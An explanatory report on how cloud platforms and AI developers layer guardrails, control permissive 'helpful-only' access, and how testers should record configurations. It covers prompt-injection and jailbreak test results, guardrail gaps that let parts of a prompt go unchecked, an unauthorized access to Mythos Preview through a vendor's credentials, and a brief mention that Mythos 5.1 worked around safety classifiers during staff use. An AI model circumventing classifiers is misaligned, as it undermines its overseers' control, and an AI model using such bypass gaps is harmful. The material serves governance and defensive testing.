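A large company may have hundreds of cloud accounts, and its security team can't inspect the filters in each. In April 2026, AWS made a central control generally available. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how an administrator specifies one guardrail in the organization's management account and attaches it to the whole organization, a group of accounts or a single account. Bedrock then applies it to every model call from those accounts, regardless of what the caller requests. An account's own administrator can enforce a second guardrail, and the application can add a third in its request.

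All three apply together, and the strictest setting takes precedence where they overlap, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). A team can therefore tighten the company's minimum but not loosen it. AWS charges for each enforced guardrail separately, so layers with overlapping filters cost more.

The central control has some gaps that an administrator has to close by hand:

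- Callers can tag parts of a prompt for checking, and if the enforced guardrail honors those tags, the untagged parts of the prompt go unchecked. AWS recommends ignoring the tags where callers might abuse them, but the sample policy in its January 2026 instructions honors them, so anyone who copies the sample gets the weaker setting.
- The administrator has to create the guardrail in every region where it should apply.
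- Enforcement can cover only a chosen list of models, and a model that the company starts using later won't be on the list unless somebody adds it.
- A wrong guardrail address in the policy leaves the safeguards unenforced and also stops the affected accounts from using Bedrock models.

Google's floor settings give central administrators much less power, though they sound similar. A company can set them for the whole organization, a folder of projects or a single project. At the organization and folder levels, they only determine which templates people may create, and screening of live Gemini traffic has to be set up in each project. When levels conflict, the lower-level setting applies. A project can replace or disable the floor it inherits, as Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains.

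An organization-wide floor on Google Cloud is therefore closer to a default than a minimum. Editing floor settings requires a particular administrator role, so the floor is binding only if the security team keeps that role to itself. If project owners also have the role, they can opt their projects out.

AWS's rule is better for a company that worries about careless teams. Google's is easier to use when some teams legitimately need looser filters, because a project can get an exception without anyone redesigning the company-wide settings.

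### A bank with three configurations

Few companies, if any, have published a detailed account of running one rented model under several guardrail configurations. Publishing their thresholds and exemptions would help attackers. The bank in this example is invented, as are all the settings, approvers and dates in the table. The bank uses one model on Bedrock for customer chat, for its fraud analysts and for red-teaming.

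| Invented example | Customer chat | Fraud analysis | Red-teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can call it | The chat application | 40 named analysts | 6 named testers |
| Harmful content | Strict on prompts and answers | Loose on prompts, strict on answers | As in customer chat, then off for comparison |
| Personal data | Replace with tags | Let through | Made-up customers only |
| Banned topics | Investment advice, other people's accounts | None | As in customer chat, then none |
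| Tools | Look up the customer's own balance | Search transactions, no payments | Copies of the chat tools on a dummy database |
| Guardrail | Chat, version 7 | Fraud, version 3 | Chat, version 7, then none |
| Approved by | Heads of security and customer service | Head of fraud and data protection officer | Head of security |
| Expires | June 30, 2027 | March 31, 2027 | January 29, 2027 |

The analysts need looser filters because they paste in material that a filter should catch, such as blackmail messages and scam scripts. They also need to see names, since a fraud search would be useless without them. In this configuration, their access to real customer data is a bigger risk than the loose prompt filter, so the data protection officer has to approve it. Their tools can search transactions but can't make payments, so the model can't send money even if a scam message instructs it to.

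The bank gives each configuration its own AWS account and enforces the chat and fraud guardrails at account level, so neither application can omit them. The red-team account has no enforced guardrail. Instead, the chat account shares its guardrail with the testers, who specify version 7 in their requests so that they attack the same filters customers meet. They then repeat successful attacks without the guardrail to see how much difference it made. If an attack works equally well with and without it, rewriting the filter may help less than changing the system prompt or removing a tool.

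The hardest decision is what to put in the organization-wide guardrail. Because the strictest setting applies, this guardrail can contain only rules that work for all three configurations. If the security team added a rule that hides account numbers, the fraud analysts would lose them even if fraud version 3 permits them. If it added a strict filter for threats, the testers could no longer remove that filter for comparison. The bank could keep the shared guardrail very small, or it could attach a strict one to the customer-facing accounts and a looser one to the accounts for the other two configurations. The second option is probably better, since a shared minimum loose enough for the red team would give customers very little protection.

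The bank should check permissions before it switches on enforcement. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* warns that calls start to fail for anyone who lacks permission to use an enforced guardrail, so the chat application would go down if it lacked that permission. AWS also doesn't let a company share a guardrail outside its organization, so a hired red-team firm would have to work from accounts inside the bank's organization. The bank should want this anyway, because it can close those accounts afterwards.

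Guardrails on these platforms don't seem to come with expiry dates, so the bank has to enforce its own. The simplest way is to grant the testers' permissions and schedule their removal for January 29 at the same time. When the customer chat configuration reaches its expiry date, the bank should review it instead, because switching off a live service or its filters would be worse than leaving an old approval in place for another week. The looser configurations get earlier dates because people rarely complain that they have too much access, so the bank is unlikely to hear about it.

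#### The same bank on the other platforms

On Foundry, the bank would deploy the model three times and give each deployment its own guardrail, with the fraud and red-team deployments in separate resources. If the chat runs as an agent, its guardrail, whether set on the agent or inherited from the model, should also check tool calls and replies. The comparison runs are harder to arrange because, without Microsoft's approval, even the loosest setting for the four core categories blocks the most severe content.

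On Google Cloud, the bank would use three projects, each with its own floor settings. This suits its mix of strict and loose teams, but two parts of the design wouldn't carry over. Model Armor can detect account numbers and produce a masked copy of the text, but it doesn't pass that copy to Gemini. In blocking mode it stops the request, so a customer who typed an account number would get no answer. The Gemini integration also doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, which customers and fraud analysts are likely to send. The bank would have to screen those with separate calls to Model Armor.

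### What the provider controls

The bank can change everything in its table without asking anyone outside, at least on Bedrock. The platform and the model's developer have their own safeguards underneath. Forrester notes that corporate customers depend on Fable 5's safeguards but don't operate them, and concludes that companies still need their own guardrails for anything they particularly want to detect or prevent.

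On Azure, Microsoft also limits how far customers can weaken their own filters. Any customer can change the severity thresholds, but turning a guardrail partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program can apply. A large bank would probably qualify, but a three-person security firm might not, even if it had better reasons for applying. Changing abuse monitoring, which is separate from the filters, requires similar approval, and some advanced models have stricter criteria.

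Approval doesn't remove every refusal. In August 2025, a customer reported on Microsoft's support forum that they were still getting refusals after disabling the content filters. Jha (2025), a moderator there, replied that the refusals probably came from the model itself.

Google adds its own filter when it hosts another company's model. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that checks images sent to Anthropic's models for child sexual abuse material. It runs separately from Anthropic's filters, so a Claude customer's requests on Google Cloud can be blocked by Google, by Anthropic or by the customer's own settings. Another platform may apply different fixed filters to the same model, so a company's configuration may not fully carry over when it switches platforms.

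The provider's layers can also change while the customer's settings stay the same. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June, harmless coding requests got flagged more often, and a customer couldn't have prevented that by freezing its own guardrail. Similarly, a numbered Bedrock version preserves only the customer's settings. It records that the violence filter is set to strict, for example, but doesn't guarantee that the classifier behind the filter will always judge a given sentence the same way.

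Google documents its changes most openly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a version from November 12, 2026 that catches more jailbreaks and more instructions hidden in material that the model reads. On July 20, Google Cloud had upgraded the filters for hate speech, harassment and other harmful content, partly to reduce false alarms. A company can pin a template to one version, but once Google classes that version as legacy, it keeps working for only 90 days before the company has to migrate, according to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*. Floor settings follow whichever version Google currently calls stable, so a company that relies on them gets the new filter automatically.

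Gemini's own safety settings are steadier, because Google doesn't update a model's filters after release. They can change a lot with the next model, though. A company that relied on the default thresholds apparently went from medium filtering to none when it moved to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without editing its configuration. Setting every threshold explicitly, even to the current default, avoids this.

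Changes in the provider's terms can matter as much as changes in its filters. Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic also applies on third-party platforms, and Forrester notes that it overrides existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out. If the bank's model were one of these, its fraud analysts' prompts, which contain real customers' names, would be kept for 30 days. The data protection officer who approved fraud version 3 may have assumed otherwise. An approval should therefore name the model, the provider's terms and the guardrail version, and it should lapse if any of the three changes.

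The bank would have to repeat a fixed set of test requests to notice changes in the filters, because its own settings would look the same. If its testers need fewer of the developer's blocks, the bank has to apply to the developer for a permissive configuration, because no setting on the cloud platform can remove those blocks.

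## Controlling who can use a permissive configuration

A bank that a developer approves for a permissive configuration has thousands of employees, many programs and perhaps a public chatbot. Nearly all of these should stay on the general-access configuration, so the developer and the bank need further checks that limit the approval to particular people, programs and requests.

OpenAI documents these checks in detail because its customers have to set up many of them. Its program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue relaxes safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. On a set of especially sensitive cyber requests, GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a Red model,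 completed 95.0%. For requests like these, giving the wrong person Red access therefore adds far more risk than giving them Blue access.

### One request through OpenAI's checks

Suppose the bank's security engineer wants to call GPT‑6 Cyber from a program she has written. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model on November 5 as one trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because it could help attackers.

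The bank starts with an intake form. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next steps. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the bank's contact to verify the business's identity, and OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks. Blue and Red need separate approvals, and GPT‑6 Cyber needs a third. No contract or purchase guarantees access. When OpenAI has finished, it sends the bank's administrator a welcome email. Every Daybreak control starts switched off, so nothing has changed yet for anyone at the bank.

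An owner of the bank's API organization, the account that contains all its projects, now has to turn on Daybreak Red in one project's settings. The project's own owner can't do this, so a team leader who wants fewer refusals has to persuade someone with wider responsibilities. Nobody can turn it on for the default project. OpenAI doesn't explain that rule, but keys probably end up in a default project when nobody has thought about where they belong. After an owner turns on Daybreak Red, the change takes effect within about 15 minutes.

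The engineer's program then needs a key from that project. Each request has to name the exact model and set the `access_programs.cyber` parameter to Red. Setting the parameter to Red doesn't switch the request to a cyber model, nor does naming a cyber model grant access to it. By default, a request to GPT‑6 Cyber must also come from a network address on an approved list. The bank has to enforce single sign-on wherever it uses Red.

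| What is missing | What the engineer gets |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's approval of the bank for Red | No Red setting to turn on, and no cyber models |
| OpenAI's approval for GPT‑6 Cyber | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber only |
| The setting on her project | Standard safeguards on general-purpose models, and no cyber models |
| A key from that project | The same, unless the key's own project also has the setting on |
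| The parameter in her request | Standard safeguards on GPT‑6.1 Terra and later models, but the highest available tier on earlier ones |
| An approved network address | A failed request to GPT‑6 Cyber |

Nearly every omission leaves her with too little access, which is the safer mistake. The exception is leaving out the parameter on older models. If a colleague who had never heard of Daybreak ran an old script in the enabled project, the script would get the most permissive tier available to that project. OpenAI reversed this default with GPT‑6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model. According to OpenAI's program overview, a request to Terra that leaves out the parameter gets standard refusals. Blue approval doesn't reduce refusals on Terra, and no approval reduces them for requests sent through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main developer interfaces, which always applies standard safeguards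 to this model.

A company that uses models from before and after the change faces two opposite defaults. It should set the parameter in every request, including to `standard` when it wants ordinary safeguards. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the same problem. The current app has a Daybreak switch that is off by default, but older models keep their previous behavior in workflows tied to old versions of the command-line tool.

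A developer who forgets the parameter is left with the strict default but may still get a good answer to an easy question and conclude that Daybreak is working. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide warns that neither an ordinary response nor seeing the model in a list confirms this. A refusal doesn't prove that Daybreak is off either, since some safeguards remain after approval. OpenAI suggests testing with a request for a local demonstration of a published flaw, similar to the bank engineer's earlier request. A refusal of that request could still mean a wrong key, a missing approval or a limit that applies to everyone.

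#### What the checks can't see

For employees who sign in to Codex or ChatGPT with their work accounts, a workspace owner turns Daybreak on for a role, such as the security team. OpenAI advises leaving it off in the workspace default. In Codex, the employee also has to switch it on before making a request. An engineer can therefore do routine coding under the ordinary safeguards and turn on the permissive configuration only for work that needs it.

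OpenAI can't tell from these checks who is typing into the bank's own software. If the bank connected its customer chat to the enabled project, every customer would get the access approved for the bank. OpenAI forbids this. Daybreak is for a company's own authorized team, and the company can't resell it, build it into a product or use it for outside clients, although a separate partner program exists for external services. But OpenAI relies on the company to follow this rule, and a careless product team could still send requests with the right key and parameter.

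OpenAI counts 2,000 approved organizations in Daybreak, so the program depends on many administrators setting it up correctly. If the wrong project has access, the onboarding guide advises the organization to pause testing and decide whether to remove the old access, then treat the new setup as not ready until someone confirms the change.

### Individual users

A freelance researcher has no organization owner to enable access, so OpenAI puts more checks on the account itself. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18 and on a paid plan. According to Biometric Update, Persona's identity check connects a real person to the account before approval, and a hardware security key protects the account at every later login.

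The researcher must first turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message, and register at least two ways of signing in. One must be a physical key that stores the login credential so that nobody can copy it to another device. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI uses signed information from the key to check which model of key it is, and currently rejects two models by name. She can start the identity check only after these steps, and passing it doesn't guarantee approval.

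Requiring a hardware key makes an account harder to steal or lend. Someone who wanted to share approved access with friends would have to hand over the key or let them use a computer that was already signed in. OpenAI announced in August that it would require hardware keys from September 1, but its help pages now list an October 1 deadline for existing members, so some people presumably kept their access without a key for a few weeks longer than planned.

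If the researcher later turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her last qualifying key, she can lose her approval. Putting the key back doesn't restore the approval. She has to verify her identity again and go through another review, which she might not pass. If she loses every way of signing in, she can start account recovery with a saved recovery key, but she has to wait 48 hours to complete it. If she has lost her recovery keys too, she may lose the account permanently. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass any of this.

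The rules are harsh on someone who loses a security key, but they make sense for an account that criminals would want. An intruder would probably try to replace the login methods, and weakening them can also end the access that made the account worth stealing.

In May, OpenAI let organizations attest that their single sign-on resists phishing instead of enrolling each person in Advanced Account Security. OpenAI is relying on the organization's word about its own logins, which is reasonable for a bank with a security department but less so for a company of five people.

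### The verification fault of August 2026

On August 19, people who had already passed OpenAI's checks found that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. One poster in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, had been using it for a day, and another for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning. On the page where they had verified themselves, they saw a prompt to start again.

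According to a notice in the thread, a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", and OpenAI had emailed them instructions for verifying again. Some users reported that this didn't work either. One described three failed attempts and said the system wouldn't allow a fourth. Another said support staff had confirmed the fault but couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Forum threads like this attract people who had problems, so the thread can't show how many others got back in without trouble.

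OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts, and it apologizes for the error. The wording suggests that OpenAI withdrew the access deliberately, perhaps because the faulty process had approved some people without checking them properly, though OpenAI doesn't say so. If that is what happened, removing access for everyone affected was defensible, since the company couldn't have known which approvals were sound.

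The process for regaining access was much weaker. OpenAI doesn't let its support staff override a verification decision, with good reason, because a persuasive impostor could otherwise talk an employee into granting access. But the rule also meant that people who lost access through OpenAI's mistake had nobody who could correct it. A small team with authority to review these cases, separate from ordinary support, would have kept most of the protection and given legitimate users a way to appeal.

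### Anthropic's programs and its 30-day record

Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing and added more from time to time. Picking members individually let Anthropic move quickly in April 2026, but that method can't work for thousands of applicants. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it said it wanted a program that cybersecurity organizations could apply to more systematically. The Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers, is now that program.

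The Life Sciences Verification Program vets people in a different field, which probably calls for different evidence. A penetration tester can show written permission from a system's owner, but nobody can give a virologist equivalent permission to study a virus, so the reviewer has to rely more on the research purpose and the institution behind it. In June, Anthropic planned to start with a small number of researchers from a variety of life-science organizations.

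In all of these programs, Anthropic can also use its record of traffic to review what approved users did. It says it won't train new models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, and will delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. The main purpose is to catch attacks that span many requests. Someone could ask for a program one harmless-looking piece at a time, and a classifier that examined each request separately might not flag any of them.

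The record is itself sensitive. A red team's prompts may describe every unpatched flaw in its employer's systems, and under this rule Anthropic holds them for a month. The company therefore logs each time a person views the data. The log won't stop an employee from reading something they shouldn't, but if someone reviews it, it gives an investigator a place to start.

Joining Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. A customer can apply separately for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the customer's traffic. For GPT‑6 Cyber, a project with Zero Data Retention generally also has to set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't explain the term, but judging by its name, it appears to be a way to run safety checks without keeping an ordinary copy of the traffic. This arrangement would suit a bank that can't leave customer data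 with a supplier. An investigator trying to reconstruct a slow attack would likely find a month of complete records more useful.

### Who can reach the models inside a laboratory

The versions of a model that customers use almost always keep some refusals, even in the most permissive tiers. A helpful-only model refuses very few requests, so the main protection against misuse is limiting who can access it. Developers have published little about who has access.

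Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models identifies one group with access to a permissive configuration, the biologists who tested a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Many more people probably work with partly unprotected versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests that the company ran without its system-level safeguards, and jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers. Astra itself still refused in these tests, so they didn't require a helpful-only version, but whoever ran them needed access to the model without its outer protections.

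The same card says OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, requires safeguards for Astra even when only staff use it. OpenAI encrypts the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) and has tightened access to them. Before staff can use a model widely as a coding agent, it has to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. A monitoring system pages people who can stop a job. OpenAI also paused existing work that didn't meet the new rules until it complied.

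These are serious measures, but they mostly concern how OpenAI protects the model. An outsider would also want to know how many employees can use Astra with safeguards off, who approves them, and how long an approval lasts. The card's section on internal deployment doesn't include these details or mention helpful-only versions. According to the section, the safeguards apply to "all tool-using inference", meaning work in which the model can act through other software. The monitoring might therefore miss someone who only asks a helpful-only version questions in a chat window, though OpenAI may well cover this in another way.

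A laboratory has good reason not to publish the names or job titles of the people with access, because that would give spies and criminals a list of targets. With little risk, it could publish the approximate number of people, the approval process and how often somebody reviews who has access. Readers could then judge whether "enhanced access controls" means a dozen people or most of the research staff.

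Outside evaluators add to the number of people who can use a permissive configuration. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator could be malicious, and that concern applies most strongly here because an evaluator may need the least protected version of a model and works on systems that the laboratory doesn't run.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders gained access through a contractor's account to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release publicly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The article cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

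Fortune (2026) described the forum as a private Discord chat and reported that one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), that member worked for a company that did evaluations for Anthropic, and the group used the member's credentials to get in. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

The group regularly used Mythos, but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That claim came from Bloomberg's source, and anyone close to the group would have had an obvious reason to make it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. All these accounts date from the first three days after the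 story broke.

If the reports are right, the group got in through a vendor, without having to defeat a classifier or break into Anthropic, so the vetting of Glasswing members wasn't the weak point. Anthropic had limited the model to a short list of organizations, but one person's credentials at the vendor could still open it to other people. The access still worked some time after the group had started using it, when somebody demonstrated it live to a reporter.

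OpenAI's later controls would have helped with only part of this. A hardware key makes it hard to share credentials in a chat group, though the contractor could still have signed in and let others use the session. A list of approved network addresses would block connections from home, unless they went through the vendor's own systems, as this group's may have. The vendor was probably in the best position to notice that several people seemed to be using one worker's account.

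### Rules for granting and withdrawing access

A strict default makes mistakes easier to find. A Terra user who leaves out the parameter gets refusals and complains, whereas under the old default they would have got extra permissions and probably said nothing. The invented bank's red-team account has a permissive default. It enforces no guardrail, so a tester who forgets to specify the chat guardrail is attacking an unfiltered model, perhaps without realizing it. The bank could create two AWS roles, one that must name the guardrail and one for the comparison runs, so that testers would have to choose the unfiltered version deliberately.

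Access should be narrow enough that a single lost credential exposes little. OpenAI, for example, limits access to a named project and its key. The Mythos Preview case suggests that limits should also apply to individuals at suppliers. A developer that gives a contractor access for evaluation work could ask for the names of the staff who need it, require each of them to use a hardware key, and let them use the model only for the tests the developer has commissioned.

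The case for making approvals expire is weaker, because none of these incidents clearly came from an outdated approval. But approvals tend to stay in force after circumstances change. Organizations that Anthropic had chosen for Mythos Preview in April could move to Mythos 5 in June and then into Specialized Access in October without new approval for current models. They may all still have deserved access, but by then the models were more capable and some of the staff had surely changed.

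OpenAI's onboarding and help pages don't list an end date for Daybreak approvals either. The nearest equivalents are the October 1 deadline for hardware keys, which required new proof from existing members, and the removal of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from the API on February 1, 2027. Renewing approval every year would be a modest burden for most customers. For a helpful-only model, access could end when the test that required it ends.

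Withdrawal has to be quick and should affect as few people as possible. In June, Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time, so a developer may need to have the relevant facts about its users before an emergency. OpenAI can also tighten a configuration without removing it, because it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Tightening seems a good first response when the evidence is ambiguous. A developer that removes access should tell the user why and, as the August fault showed, have someone available who can reverse a mistake.

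Logs are only useful if somebody reads them before the developer deletes them. Anthropic's 30-day retention period would probably have been enough in the Mythos Preview case, where the story broke within about that time. But if someone used stolen access for two months without being noticed, only the second month would still be on record. For the few accounts with the most permissive access, a developer could review use every week, checking for new locations, unusual hours and more activity than one person could plausibly produce.

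## Choosing and recording the configuration for each test

A tester with access to several configurations has to choose which one to test, and that choice largely determines what the result means. Suppose the bank's engineer reports that a model refused 95% of attack requests. If she tested the bare model, she has learned something about its training. But if she tested the bank's chat application, the developer's classifiers or the bank's own filters may have blocked most of the requests, and the model might have complied without them. Her colleagues can't tell which case applies unless she records the configuration she tested.

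### Matching the configuration to the question

| Question | Configuration to test | What the result can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the most harm the model could help with? | Classifiers off, plus a helpful-only model if refusals would lower the score | What an ordinary customer could get from it |
| What has the model learned to refuse? | Released weights, with no system prompt or classifiers | How a product built on the model behaves |
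| What will a user see? | The whole product, including its system prompt and classifiers | Which layer produced the behavior |
| How hard is the model to misuse? | Every safeguard on, with skilled people trying to get past them | That nobody will succeed later |

Which guardrails a tester has to remove for a capability test depends on whether the model will attempt the task. In a test on known Firefox crashes, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, so its own refusals can't have lowered the score much. But Anthropic needed a helpful-only version to test a simulated influence campaign, in which the model runs fake social media accounts to depress turnout or inflame social divisions, because the fully trained model refused to take part. The helpful-only version earned median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, higher than any of the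 three earlier models in the comparison.

Anthropic still called that result inconclusive, because the scores were close to the maximum and Claude models played the people being persuaded. Removing the refusals was necessary, but it couldn't show whether real voters would be as easy to influence as those models.

For its biology tests, Anthropic used the earlier helpful-only snapshot where refusals would have lowered scores, and the final model for two automated tests on predicting and designing biological sequences. This seems sensible in general. A tester can start with the released weights and no classifiers, then switch to a helpful-only model for the tasks where refusals appear. The helpful-only version is a different model with its own faults, so there is little reason to use it for tasks the released model doesn't refuse.

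Testing the bare model shows what training achieves without other guardrails. Anthropic sent harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, in seven languages and across 16 policy areas. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many that it marked as failures discouraged drug use. The claude.ai system prompt reduces the problem, so the finding matters most to companies that write their own system prompts.

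Even these two figures come from slightly different setups. Fable 5.1 always runs with thinking on, which means it reasons at length before it answers, but for models that can run with or without thinking, Anthropic averages the results from both modes.

The claude.ai results in the same chapter are closer to a user's experience, but Anthropic ran those tests with a near-final version of the site's system prompt and without the real-time probes that protect the live product. A real user's request might trigger a classifier or be answered by another model, so these results reflect the system prompt more than the whole product. Prompts can also change shortly before launch. After reviewers saw the model sometimes validate self-harm as a way of coping, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai prompt. A tester should keep a copy of the exact prompt, because "the claude.ai prompt" could mean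 a different text a week later.

Testing resistance to misuse requires turning on every safeguard and using a capable attacker. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four sessions each produced one with help from a less capable model. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. These results are encouraging, but a criminal group could spend far longer than 74 hours. They also apply only to the classifiers running at the time, so the record needs the date and, if the developer will provide it, the classifier version.

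### What "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" mean in the 5.1 card

Anthropic writes that its choice between Fable and Mythos for each test is "noted clearly throughout" the card. Someone who reads every introduction and caption can usually work out which configuration was running, but can't tell from the names alone.

| Part of the card | Name used | What was running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | Mythos 5.1 | Some safeguards relaxed for vetted users |
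| Cyber tests | Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards off, through the API |
| Harmful requests, in the definitions | Mythos 5.1 | API with no system prompt and no production classifiers |
| Harmful requests, in the main tables | Fable 5.1 | The same API setup in one column, claude.ai's system prompt in the other |
| Malicious coding requests | Mythos 5.1 | Claude Code's system prompt and tools, with no added safeguards |
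| Prompt injection | Fable 5.1 | Blocking classifiers on, with fallback to an Opus model |

In the chapter on harmful requests, "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" are interchangeable unless the chapter distinguishes them. Where it does, "Mythos 5.1" is supposed to mean the API without a system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" claude.ai. But the main tables give Fable 5.1 a score for both the API and claude.ai. In the table on election questions, the row is labeled Mythos 5.1, with a note that its claude.ai score came from Fable 5.1.

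A mix-up like this often does no harm because the weights are identical, but it matters more when the finding concerns the safeguards. Anthropic describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers during staff use, attributing them to Mythos 5.1 in the summary and to Fable 5.1 in the detailed account. The two names suggest different classifiers, so readers trying to learn from these cases can't be sure which ones were in place.

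The card is also inconsistent about which weights were tested. The summary of its risk chapter attributes all the chapter's evaluations to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but the biology section describes several snapshots, including the earlier helpful-only one. The more detailed statement is presumably right, but a reader who stopped at the summary would think every biology score came from the model Anthropic released.

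In June, two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer, for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. Since even the company that makes both configurations can mislabel them, an outside tester should record the parts of each configuration as well as its name.

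### Settings that the name leaves out

With fallback on, a model other than the one named may answer. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 as a coding agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Without specialized defenses against such attacks, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, because the cyber classifier kept triggering. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded.

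The 9.26% figure is useful to a customer who will run Fable with fallback and wants to know the risk. It would mislead someone deciding which model resists attacks best, because it mostly describes Opus 4.8. A tester can serve both readers by reporting how many answers came from each model.

Defaults can also change during a series of tests. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking. Anthropic had changed the API so that newer models use thinking unless the request turns it off, and Gray Swan's requests had left the parameter unset. OpenAI's change to the default for its Daybreak parameter could lead a tester to mislabel runs in the same way. Setting every parameter explicitly takes a few minutes and prevents most of these errors.

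Comparisons between developers are harder to keep fair. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 prompt injection attacks, 15 attempts gave a 1.0% chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against the best model from another developer. The Claude models ran with blocking classifiers and fallback but without their specialized prompt injection defenses. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 may well be the most robust of these models, but the results reflect the configurations as much as the models, and nobody outside the companies can fully separate the two effects.

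Testers sometimes switch off a protection to measure its effect, and the result can describe a configuration that isn't sold. In its browser tests, Anthropic turned off the probes that detect injected instructions, although Claude Cowork, the product it was testing, always runs them. The comparison is legitimate and Anthropic labels it clearly, but it would be wrong to quote the score without probes as Claude Cowork's.

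The test software, or harness, needs recording too. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1's average rose from 11.80 flags to 12.61 when the harness prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early. Anthropic used the benchmark's standard harness and warns that its safeguards-off scores may not be comparable with public leaderboards. The grader can also matter and should be recorded. In ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test, the model under test also judged whether each of its successful exploits had used the intended flaw. Anthropic's account of the benchmark mentions a check of this kind of judge against expert-audited records, which helps but doesn't remove the need to tell readers who the grader was.

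The type of account can affect results on OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. But if an outside tester sends attack prompts from an ordinary account for a week, OpenAI could plausibly flag them as a high-risk user, and Astra refuses more requests from those users. The tester might then be testing a stricter configuration at the end of the week than at the start, without having changed any settings. Using an account that the developer has registered for testing would avoid this.

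OpenAI's system card for Astra is easier to follow on this point than Anthropic's because it describes test conditions instead of labeling them with product names. xAI's separate Grok 4 results for the web and the API are also clear. Neither approach is complete, but both are more definite than a name that changes meaning between chapters.

### The UK's network test of December 2026

A result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, shows how many conditions can matter in a single test. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether models could break into a fairly well-defended system by themselves. It had put the network's design through a security review and hadn't deliberately planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run,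 while GPT‑5.6 Sol never did.

The results count only "completed" runs, which excludes one. GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Excluding that run is fair because it provides no evidence about the model, as long as the report mentions it.

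Three further conditions affect how to read the result. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

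Disabling the safeguards was the right choice for a test of capability. The simulation's lack of defenders is a limitation, because an alert security team might have noticed an intruder during even the quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

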